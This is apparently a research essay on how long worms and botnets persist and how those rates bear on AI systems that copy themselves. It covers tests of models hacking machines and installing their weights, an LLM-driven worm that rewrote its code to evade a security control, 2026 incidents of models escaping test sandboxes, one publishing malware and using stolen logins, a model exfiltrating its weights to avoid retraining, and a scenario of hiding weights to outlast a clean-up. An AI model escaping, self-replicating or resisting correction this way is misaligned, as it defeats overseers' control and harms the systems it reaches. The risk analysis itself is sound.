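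We can't count undiscovered programs, but we can check how much they could matter. If there were four, each with copies still running after five years, the share of programs lasting that long would rise from 4 in 8 to 8 in 12 (67%) among the remembered cases. With the 72 forgotten failures included, it would rise from 4 in 80 (5%) to 8 in 84 (about 10%). A few hidden cases could therefore double the broader rate, but it would take dozens to raise it to 50%, the current rate among the remembered cases.

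### How long computer viruses lasted

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) measured lifetimes for a much larger group, the 814 viruses covered by monthly reports in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin from February 1996 to March 2000. It calculated the fraction of viruses still being reported a given time after they first appeared.

Many viruses disappeared within two months. After that the survivors declined at a steady rate, with the fraction remaining proportional to exp(−*t*/τ), where τ (tau) is a survivor's average remaining lifetime. This was about 14 months (a half-life of about ten months) for boot viruses, which hide in the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts, and for macro viruses, which hide in documents. For viruses that infect program files, it was six to nine months (a half-life of about four to six months).

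These are lifetimes of whole viruses, not of infections on single machines. The paper describes them as very long because antivirus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks of the first report.

The true lifetimes were probably longer still, because the analysis included only viruses that both appeared and died during the 50 months of data. It left out any virus still circulating in March 2000, however old. If viruses lasted 24 months on average, with lifetimes following the same exponential curve, and new ones appeared at a constant rate, those that appeared and died within the window would average just under 12 months. The researchers fitted a curve instead of taking an average, so the size of the bias in their figures may be different, but it still makes lifetimes look too short. The analysis also counted a virus as dead when reports of it stopped, which could happen while a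 few copies were still running.

### Why viruses persist at low levels

The long lifetimes were puzzling because the viruses were also rare. In the standard model, a virus well above the threshold infects a large share of machines. White and colleagues simulated a virus with *b* five times *r*, which by the formula 1 − *r*/*b* should level off at 80% of machines. Real viruses lasted for months or years on a tiny fraction of computers. The standard model can produce that only if nearly every virus is just above the threshold, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

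Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani explained it by the shape of the network. In the standard model, all machines have about the same number of connections. In a scale-free network, most machines have few connections, but a small number of hubs have very many. A hub catches the virus often and passes it to many neighbours, so the virus can survive around the hubs even if it spreads too weakly to survive elsewhere. In a sufficiently large network of this kind, the threshold disappears and every virus can persist, though weak ones infect only a very small share of machines.

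For the type of network they simulated, the infected share of machines is approximately:

2 × exp(−1 / (*m*λ))

Here λ is the rate at which an infection passes along one connection, divided by the rate at which machines are cleaned, and *m* is the number of connections each new machine makes when it joins. With *m* = 3, machines have six connections on average. About 7% of machines are infected when λ = 0.1, and only about 0.25% when λ = 0.05. If every machine had exactly six connections, an infection would need λ above roughly 1/6 to persist, so a virus with either of these values would die out.

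The explanation has limits. *The Spread of Viruses and Bugs in Self Organizing Networks* (2011) notes that a finite network has a threshold above zero, and that the model's network never changes once built. *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, a fuller paper by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, also recovers the ordinary threshold when nodes with very many connections are rare enough. The theory suits viruses that spread by email between people who know each other, but it is less relevant to Code Red and Slammer, which tried random addresses. The 2001 paper also said that nobody had seen a virus grow exponentially in the wild, but Code Red did so that year.

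A simpler explanation for Conficker's long tail is that nobody was looking after many of the infected machines. Both mechanisms could operate at once, and the published counts can't separate them.

White and colleagues concluded from the IBM data that antivirus software worked well inside an organisation, but that the big worldwide shifts in how common viruses were came from changes in the computers themselves. The Brain virus of 1987 spread when people started their computers from floppy disks. It declined once most PCs had hard disks, and between 1990 and 1995 it appeared only once in the monitored population. Stoned, once the most common virus in the world, could spread only through a computer's main floppy drive. White and colleagues attribute its decline to the switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disks.

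By contrast, a large one-off clean-up had little lasting effect. In March 1992, news stories about a virus called Michelangelo led people around the world to check their computers, and they found about three times as many infections with another virus, Stoned, as with Michelangelo. Virus incidents fell for a few months and then rose again. Removing copies lowers the number of infected machines, but the virus can grow back if *b* and *r* stay the same.

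### Estimating survival when some cases are unfinished

Eight cases with a known answer is a small sample, and discarding the unfinished cases wastes evidence. For example, the PlugX worm was still running after more than four years, although nobody has reported whether it lasted five.

The Kaplan-Meier method, a standard tool in medical trials, includes each program for as long as somebody observed it. Each time a program ends, the analyst calculates the fraction of programs under observation just before that moment that continued. Multiplying these fractions up to a given time gives the share of programs that survive to that time. A program still running when last observed counts in the denominator until then, but is not counted as an ending.

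Thirteen of the 19 programs have a usable date for their end or for the last time somebody saw them running. Five ended:

| Time since release | Program that ended | Under observation just before | Fraction that continued | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Xerox PARC worm | 13 | 12/13 | 92% |
| 1 month | Morris | 12 | 11/12 | 85% |
| 5 months | Welchia | 11 | 10/11 | 77% |
| 3 years | Stuxnet | 7 | 6/7 | 66% |
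| 7 years | Emotet | 3 | 2/3 | 44% |

Eleven programs were still under observation at the age when Welchia ended, but only seven at the age when Stuxnet did. The four that left the count were Welchia itself and three unfinished cases. Observation stopped after ten months for BADBOX 2.0 and after about a year for Blaster and Shai-Hulud. Mozi, GameOver Zeus and the PlugX worm left the count between four and four and a half years. Conficker and Mirai were still running after about ten years.

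No program ended between three and seven years, so the estimated share with a copy running at five years is 66%. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate the uncertainty of such an estimate, gives a standard error of 14 percentage points and a 95% interval of 38% to 94%.

Dropping the unfinished cases would have made the programs look much shorter-lived, because those cases are mostly the ones that are slow to end. Of the five programs that ended, only Emotet lasted five years, which is 20%. The median lifetime of those five is five months, while the Kaplan-Meier curve doesn't fall below one half until seven years. Treating each last sighting as an ending is also wrong. It would leave three of 13 programs, or 23%, surviving at five years.

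The 66% rests on some generous assumptions. One is that Stuxnet, Welchia and Emotet were gone once their stop date or removal timer had passed, though a few copies on computers with the wrong date may have kept running. Another is that programs that drop out of observation have the same chance of surviving as those that stay, which is doubtful because researchers tend to stop counting a botnet once it has become small. This second assumption looks safe for GameOver Zeus. If its decline of 3% a week continued, about 11,000 addresses a day would still have been infected at the five-year mark.

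The seven-year median is much less reliable than the five-year figure. Only three programs were under observation when Emotet ended, and if police had not removed it, the curve would still be at 66%.

How the five programs ended matters more than the median. A stop command ended the Xerox worm, built-in stop dates ended Welchia and Stuxnet, and the police timer ended Emotet. Only the Morris worm ended because people cleaned their machines one by one, and it was unusually easy to remove. In the other eight cases, some copies were still running when observers last looked.

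### What GovAI's worm study measures

The most careful recent attempt to forecast AI risk from past worms, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), measures how often worms cause great economic damage. Halstead and Righetti, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group, ask how much more damage worms would do if AI let ordinary hackers write "elite exploits", programs that break into widely used software without any action by the victim. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters from July 2025 to January 2026.

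The calculations start from a list of 17 major worms released between 1999 and 2017. To be included, a worm had to affect a significant number of companies, and at least one public source had to estimate its damage at more than $800 million. These criteria select for successful worms, and the paper also expresses distrust of the damage figures. The list puts damage from SoBig, a 2003 email worm, at $65 billion, while estimates given at a single congressional hearing that year ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

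Halstead and Righetti consider the list more useful for showing a trend. It contains 13 worms from 1999 to 2004 but only four from 2005 to 2023, a fall from about two a year to one every five years. A base rate averaged over the whole period would therefore be far too high for the later years. They attribute the decline to better security, including spam filters and automatic updates. The share of Windows XP users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90% after Microsoft made automatic patching the default.

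They base their own rate only on worms that encrypted, wiped or corrupted data and caused at least $1 billion in damage. Two worms have met those criteria since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, which gives a rate of about 13% a year. They estimate the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, which averages on the order of $1 billion a year over the period.

An academic study also supports the White House estimate of NotPetya's damage. It found $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion in lost revenue at their customers, which together come close to $10 billion. However, some of that revenue probably went to competitors, so it was not all a loss to society. A cruder calculation based on a Ukrainian minister's claim gives only $2.6 billion.

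Two events in 16 years are weak evidence for an annual rate. If we treat each year as a trial, the Jeffreys interval for 2 in 16 is 3% to 34%. This interval is too narrow, because the two worms appeared within seven weeks of each other and used the same leaked exploit. Counting 2017 as one bad year gives 1 in 16, or 6%, with an interval of 1% to 26%.

The survey asked how the probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 would change if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits. The median expert's estimate rose about 3.5-fold, to 41%, and the median forecaster's rose threefold, to 15%. Only 21 people answered that round, eight of them experts, and the experts were a convenience sample. Halstead and Righetti advise treating the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. They also note that AI models became much better at writing exploits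 soon after the survey.

None of these numbers measures the probability that a worm becomes impossible to remove. The study leaves out botnets and worms that change their own code after release, and its damage estimates don't depend on how long copies survive. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two worms used to calculate its base rate, were among the quickest to be stopped. Conficker, which outlasted both, doesn't count towards the 13% because it didn't destroy data.

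### Rates a careful analyst could state

Each rate needs its condition stated with it. "A program that became well known" below means one like the 19 in the pooled table.

| What is being estimated | Central figure | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of a program that became well known have no means of recall | 50% | 30% to 70% | 9 of 18 cases |
| Defenders fail to neutralise such a program | 20% | 1% to 50% | 3 of 14 cases, or 1 of 14 if two current ones end |
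| Some copy of such a program is running after five years | 65% | 40% to 95% | Kaplan-Meier, 13 cases |
| Some copy of any self-copying program, including failures, is running after five years | 5% | 1% to 10% | The same cases, adjusted with IBM's figures |
| Time for owners to remove 99% of copies | 10 years | 3 to 18 years | GameOver Zeus and Conficker |
| Time for a working removal order or stop date to clear most copies | Weeks | 1 week to 3 months | Mozi, Welchia and Emotet |
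| A data-destroying worm causes at least $1 billion in damage in a given year | 6% to 13% | 1% to 34% | WannaCry and NotPetya |

The first three ranges are mostly rounded statistical intervals. The fourth is a judgement, because nobody knows how many programs failed or remain hidden. The removal times span observed or extrapolated cases, so a future program could easily fall outside them. The time for a removal order starts when somebody sends it or when the stop date arrives, and excludes any wait for legal permission. It applies only if most copies can receive and execute the order.

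If damage and persistence were unrelated, the rows could be multiplied together. A 13% annual chance of a very damaging worm and a 20% chance that defenders fail to neutralise a program would then give a 2.6% annual chance of a worm that is both very damaging and persistent. But in these cases, the more damaging programs seem to be less persistent. NotPetya, for example, did enormous damage but soon disabled most of its own copies.

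## What AI systems can now do to copy themselves

The rates calculated from worms and botnets can apply to AI only if an AI system can copy itself to further machines without a person starting each copy. By May 2026, an openly downloadable model had done this in a test, breaking into three machines in turn and installing itself on each with no human help after the first instruction. But researchers had told it to do this and had made the machines easy to break into. AI models also broke into real companies' systems by accident in 2026, but no model copied itself in the cases with a full public account.

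### What an AI system has to copy

A worm is usually one small program, but an AI agent has three parts: the weights, the prompt (its written instructions) and a harness (the program that runs the model's commands and returns the results). To copy all three, the agent has to get into another machine, transfer the weights, install the software that runs them and start a new agent there. Installing the software is hard because a set-up that works on one machine often fails on another with a different chip or operating system.

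Researchers first tested self-copying without requiring the model to break into another machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Palisade Research, reports that Pan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B direct access to a second machine in 2025, and the model copied itself there in 70% of attempts. Another test from that year, RepliBench, scored the necessary skills separately. In 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. That doesn't mean it could have completed all the steps in a row, since an agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes all ten only 35% of the time.

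An agent may be able to copy itself with much less data if it doesn't copy the model it runs on. *Personality self-replicators* points out that OpenClaw and similar agents consist of about 50 kilobytes of text files that tell a model how to behave. Such an agent could copy only these files and keep using a model that a company hosts. The company could stop the copies by closing their accounts, so this section mainly covers agents that also copy a model.

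### From 6% to 81% in nine months

Palisade's researchers put an agent on one machine and a website with a deliberate flaw on another. They told the agent to break into the second machine and install a model there, and counted a run as a success only if that model answered questions.

| Model | What it installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
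| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Another model | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
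| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead, from files that the researchers had left on the first machine. The 81% is therefore the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 installed another developer's model. The highest rate for a model copying itself is 33%.

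The improvement between the Opus models came entirely from installing the copy. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run they didn't refuse, but Opus 4 transferred the weights in only eight of 36 runs. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 but produced a working copy in only six. The 95% intervals for the success rate are 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

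Whether to count refusals depends on who starts the spread. Someone who releases an AI worm on purpose can reword the request until the model agrees, or retrain an open model to stop refusing, so the higher figures are fairer in that case. A model that refuses to break into a machine when asked is presumably less likely to do it unasked, though the experiment didn't test that.

In the test that best matches the definition of self-propagating software, researchers used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. It broke into the second, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and started a new agent, which went on to the third. The chain reached the fourth machine after 2 hours and 41 minutes, although each target had a different security flaw. The researchers then shut the chain down while the last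 copy was still working.

That was a single run, so it shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed. In a separate test with the largest Qwen model, the researchers saved each successful copy and used it to start the next stage. The success rate fell from 19% at the first stage to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one attempt per stage, the chance of completing all three would be about one in a thousand.

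A real program could keep trying to copy itself. To spread, each copy has to produce more than one successor on average before somebody removes it. A copy that succeeds 33% of the time needs just over three attempts, and one that succeeds 6% of the time needs about 17. Successful attempts took 30 to 60 minutes each. If failures take about as long, a copy could make three attempts in an afternoon, provided it could find three suitable machines.

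Finding suitable targets would probably be the hardest part outside a laboratory. The targets in these tests needed a data-centre graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, or two for the largest model, and few servers that are open to the internet have one. The prompt also named the target. Each website had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details for the whole machine, which real websites rarely do. Security experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving a model's large files across a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

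### A worm that adapts to each machine

Guan and colleagues built a worm around an openly downloadable model and tested how far it would spread through an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, all cut off from the internet. The machines included Linux servers, Windows machines and simulated household devices, and each had at least one real, common vulnerability. The researchers ran the test 15 times, each time starting the worm on a single attacking machine and leaving it alone for seven days.

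| Stage | Success per attempt | Average after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the vulnerability | 82% | 31.3 vulnerabilities |
| Take full control of the machine | 44% | 23.1 machines |
| Start a new copy there | 88% of machines under its control | 20.4 machines |

The worm therefore reached about 62% of the network. (The paper also reports that it took control of 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% seems to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities.) Copies made further copies for five generations on average and seven at most. More than half of the attempts to take control failed, usually because the model's approach was right but its code was faulty. Repeated attempts made up for these failures, since another copy would probably attack a machine that had resisted the first.

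The 88% result depended heavily on the researchers' help. The model kept making mistakes when it tried to install the worm unaided, so they wrote tools to package, install and start the program, and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. This help doesn't disqualify the result, because people also wrote the copying mechanism of every earlier worm. But the copying was less independent than in the Palisade tests, where the model chose how to transfer and install itself.

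A second reservation about whether the whole worm spread is that it did not copy its model in the main experiment. The worm is designed to put a full copy of its model on any machine with a suitable graphics chip, and copies of the worm on other machines send their queries to those models. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have such a chip. The researchers had only 30 chips for all their parallel runs, so every copy used a shared pool of chips outside the imitation company instead. They tested the missing step separately, and the worm set up its own working model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. They accept that the worm may have spread faster in the main experiment than it would for an attacker who starts with one chip.

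The worm could also exploit vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training had ended. The researchers added three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and gave the worm access to the published advisories. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Earlier worms could use a new flaw only if an author wrote the attack.

The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around a security control, although nobody had told it to modify itself. The researchers therefore didn't trust its logs and checked each machine directly before counting it as infected. Such a program might also change or remove a stop date written into its code.

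As in the Palisade tests, the worm faced no active defenses. The network had no antivirus software, active firewall, or well-protected machines that would have slowed the worm down. Guan and colleagues also deliberately left out features that would have helped it hide. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can drive a worm from one vulnerable machine to the next, but very weak evidence about how far such a worm would spread in a real company.

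### TV boxes and emulated devices

The machines in those experiments relied on data-centre chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, argue that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman work at Anthropic. Three of their tests matter most here:

1. **Running a model on cheap hardware.** They spread a 26-billion-parameter model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, over 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one.
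2. **Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware.** A model with 9 billion parameters got another small model running on eight of nine types of hardware.
3. **Spreading.** They set up eight cloud machines to imitate Android devices, planted an AI-driven worm on one and told it to reach the rest. With GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials.

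华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the fifth trial reached seven devices and that the researchers divided the model among the TV boxes by hand. At 0.39 tokens a second, writing a page of 1,000 tokens would take 43 minutes. According to the same report, a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with 2 million devices, could use this method to form about 133,000 groups of 15, which together would match roughly 40 data-centre chips. Such a network would be very hard to switch off but would have little computing power.

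In the third test, GLM-5.2 was too large for the emulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. The server was the equivalent of a botnet's command channel, and switching it off would have ended the spread. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound because the devices also had an open port that required no login.

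The model that fitted on the TV boxes did not spread. A larger model did, but it was too big for the boxes. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman wrote in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

They roughly estimate that a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Anyone with the same set-up can check this by running the test on newer models. There may also be ways to get more out of existing models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success at installing a model rose from 45% in the first generation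 to as much as 84%, without any retraining. Letting the small model query a much stronger one for advice reportedly didn't help, because it couldn't identify useful questions.

Zhou and Freeman expect that even a working version would spread far more slowly than Code Red or Slammer did, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days, a program that started on one device would need about nine weeks to reach 2 million. But fast16 went unnoticed for much longer than nine weeks.

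Saxton's test gives some idea of what fits on a single cheap device today. He put a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that runs his household lights, which has 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second and passed six of eight checks, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list of devices he had given it. A model four times the size would not fit alongside the computer's normal job. Six prompts in one evening can only illustrate the problem, which is that a model small enough for such a device makes basic mistakes, and copying itself would require many correct steps in a row.

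### The critics' case

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic had set up its experiment to succeed and still hadn't shown what the title claimed, Nolan reports. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread, and that the target machines didn't require a password. In his view, the tests didn't show self-replication, hacking or agency.

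He is largely right about the first two points for this experiment, since GLM-5.2 installed a different model on devices that had been left open. The Palisade chain is better evidence on both, because Qwen3.6-27B broke into each machine and copied its own weights, although it needed much better hardware.

The lack of agency matters less. The Morris worm had no goals either, and a person who tells an AI model to spread is a concern whether or not the model wants to. If the worry is that a model will start copying itself on its own initiative, Kurtzer's objection holds, and it applies equally to the other two experiments.

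Nobody tried to remove the copies in these experiments, a limitation that received less attention. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to prepare for a world in which such replicators are "here to stay". The experiments can't support that advice by themselves, though it may be good. They give some evidence about the rate of new infections, *b*, but none about the removal rate, *r*, which determined how long past worms survived.

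### Whether models try to copy themselves unasked

Evidence on AI self-replication is limited. The UK government's AI Security Institute wants to detect this ability early because the consequences may be especially hard to reverse. According to the Palisade paper, models' scores on the institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute reported no case of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

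Models have tried to copy themselves in experiments that gave them a reason to. Greenblatt and colleagues, cited in the Palisade paper, trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights, or what the test presented as its weights, in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. These results show that a model can try to copy itself as a means to another goal. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to bring the behaviour out.

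While the scores were rising, Anthropic and OpenAI gave replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic originally listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### The break-ins of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI models that nobody had asked to spread got into real systems their developers had never meant them to reach. These incidents are the closest AI has come to the recorded escapes of worms.

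On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three similar cases. It found a fourth in August. In all four, Claude was asked to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's computers and told that it had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that these models did not have to break out as OpenAI's did, because somebody had misconfigured the test environment and left the internet connection open.

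| Model | How it got out | What it reached | Did it copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Broke out of a sandbox | The internet | No |
| OpenAI models | Broke out through an unknown flaw | Hugging Face's internal systems | Unknown |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Open connection | Other organisations' systems | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Open connection | A real company's customer data | No |
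| Claude Mythos 5 | Open connection | 15 systems, then a security company's database | No |
| Anthropic research model | Open connection | One company's application | No |

The Mythos 5 case came closest to spreading. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used login details from that system to get further into the company's network. The package was ordinary malware, and Claude itself stayed where it was.

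None of the five incidents in which the outcome is known left a surviving copy of the model. This is little evidence about how hard a copy would be to remove, because none of these models tried to make one. The Jeffreys interval for zero in five is 0% to 38%, but it assumes the incidents are independent samples of AI break-ins. These were not independent, since all five involved one company's models and four took place in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic reports that each of its four incidents involved a single instance of Claude that kept to its assigned exercise and never tried to hide what it had done.

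The list is also incomplete. It leaves out an incident that UK AISI reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. It also leaves out the OpenAI agent that got online from a training sandbox and was stopped after two and a half hours, and cases that other companies have disclosed.

People were also slow to notice these break-ins. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August. Two of the first three organisations could be reached by the end of July, and neither had detected anything. After the fourth case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. A scan like that would probably catch a model copying itself out of one of Anthropic's own tests, but it can't find a copy of an open model that somebody else has started on their own machine. The number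 of known AI escapes, like the number of known worms, therefore depends on who is looking and where.

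## Where the comparison with AI fails, and in which direction

AI systems are harder to spread than worms, but one that did spread widely would probably be harder to remove. Spreading is harder mainly because the files are large and few computers can run them. Removal would be harder because the system could react, for example by finding another way in after a patch or by renting computers.

Reactions to Palisade's self-replication tests tended to stress either the danger or the reasons for less concern. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes a warning that before long "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that self-replication was probably less urgent than ransomware and stolen passwords.

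### Large files, scarce chips and visible traffic

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long. The weights of the largest Qwen model in the Palisade tests took up about 119 gigabytes, over 300 million times as much. Sending the weights takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit a second, and 13 hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second.

Watkins therefore doubted that the tests carry over to real networks. He said that copying a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network", and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too much computing power to replicate. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, described the Palisade agent as "more a worm with a planner attached".

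Watkins is probably right about the most powerful models, but the relevant model is the smallest one that can copy itself. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more reliably than the model four times its size. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a common technique, it would be about 13.5 gigabytes, which the same home connection could send in an hour and a half. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that models of this size can run on high-end consumer graphics cards.

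For now, the shortage of suitable chips lowers *b*, the rate of new infections, because most machines that a copy could break into can't run it. The shortage also raises *r*, the removal rate, because owners have more reason to remove a copy. Renting a chip that can run the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy that occupies one for a month uses $720 to $1,440 of computing time, while the owner of a PC infected with Conficker lost almost nothing.

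The worm that Guan and colleagues built partly avoids the shortage, because its copies on ordinary machines use the models on the few machines that have a chip. Guan and colleagues stress that removing any single machine would not stop the worm. But disconnecting the five machines that were meant to have chips would be easier than cleaning all 33. Copies that lost contact with all five would keep running but could not plan an attack. The TV-box design of Zhou and Freeman would remove this weakness, but it would generate only 0.39 tokens a second.

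Defenders could also look for the copying itself. The Palisade paper lists large file transfers, unusual chip use, new model-serving programs and network scanning as warning signs, but explains why they might not be enough. The agents used four transfer methods and set up each copy differently, and AI companies routinely move large models. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

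That median covers all kinds of intruders, including quiet ones, whereas 119 gigabytes leaving an accountant's office would be conspicuous. The same transfer would look normal in a data centre full of AI chips, where a copy would try to go. Nobody has measured how well defenders would do, because neither test included active defences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats Guan and colleagues' experiment as stronger evidence of adaptation than of stealth. Visible traffic probably makes neutralisation easier on monitored networks, but it would make little difference in homes, where nobody monitors it.

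### Providers that can cut a model off

The strongest models run only on a few companies' servers. If an agent depends on one of these models, the company hosting it can close the agent's account, which is even simpler than seizing a botnet's central servers. The model would first have to steal its own weights to escape this control. No worm depended on a supplier in this way, so the historical rates overstate how hard it is to neutralise an agent that runs on a hosted model.

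Open models have no such supplier. In some of the Palisade runs, however, the agent downloaded the weights from the public platform Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, which nobody had suggested. The platform could have blocked those downloads. In most successful runs the agent copied the files directly, so blocking the downloads would have slowed replication without stopping it.

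Dependence on providers lasts only until somebody publishes a good enough model. Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents about two ways to use the time before a dangerous capability becomes openly available: keeping the model on the developer's servers with safeguards, or giving vetted defenders an unrestricted version four months before publishing the weights. The median expert and the median forecaster thought each would reduce the risk from worms, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some argued that much of the benefit would disappear once the weights were published.

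### Who would want to clean up

Few people had a reason to remove Conficker after 2009, but an AI system copying itself around the world would attract far more attention. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times, in which participants played the US National Security Council's top committee and had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

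But the exercise began with an attack already under way, so it can't show how hard governments would work to remove copies that were doing nothing obvious. Alarm among officials also doesn't reach the owner of a cheap TV box. Even Welchia, which caused obvious trouble, apparently stayed on most of the machines it infected until its stop date. In a summary on the CleverHans website, the researchers behind the AI-driven worm warn that low costs make every machine on the internet a potential target, if only for launching further attacks. Many owners of infected machines would never notice.

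Some owners might even want to keep a copy. People already choose to run AI models every day, and a copy, unlike Conficker, could do useful work for the machine's owner or share its earnings. There is no known case of this with a self-copying system. Stronger motives to remove copies should make neutralisation more likely and speed up the early part of a clean-up, but they may do little to clear the last few per cent of machines.

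### Patching one flaw among many

A patch works best against a program that depends on the one flaw the patch fixes. Suppose five flaws are each present on 20% of machines, independently of one another. A worm that exploits one of them can infect 20% of machines, but none once everyone installs the patch for that flaw. A system that can exploit all five can infect 67% of machines, and can still infect 59% after everyone installs the same patch.

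Guan and colleagues add that an AI-driven worm could act on newly published flaws within days, before many organisations install the patch.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* replies that some defences still work against an adaptive worm. Administrators can cancel stolen passwords, isolate infected machines and divide a network so that machines in one part can't reach those in another. These measures block the worm's route to a machine, whichever flaw it would have exploited there. The contrast with older worms is also smaller than it looks. Patching alone was not a complete remedy for Conficker in 2008 either, because that worm could also guess weak passwords and spread on USB drives.

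Defenders can use the same abilities. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find flaws and patch them, and an organisation that did this regularly would leave attackers fewer ways in. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders gain more, but Halstead and Righetti found broad agreement that writing elite exploits is the hardest step in building a major worm. The median expert in their survey expected AI to make that step much easier by 2031, and the median forecaster by 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

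This difference raises the chance of spread. It also makes neutralisation harder, because defenders would have to keep closing routes after closing the first.

### Copies that respond to defenders

Worms could respond to defenders only when their authors released a new version. Conficker's authors needed weeks to respond after defenders blocked their domain names, and Emotet's operators needed ten months to rebuild. An AI system could in principle respond within minutes, on every infected machine, with no operator for police to arrest.

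Gruetzemacher gives an example of how such a system might outlast a clean-up. Before defenders cut it off, the system splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many household devices. A small program monitors news reports and, when they indicate that governments are relaxing their measures, reassembles the pieces and restarts the system. He accepts that running a model this way could be too slow. The system would also need login details for all the devices.

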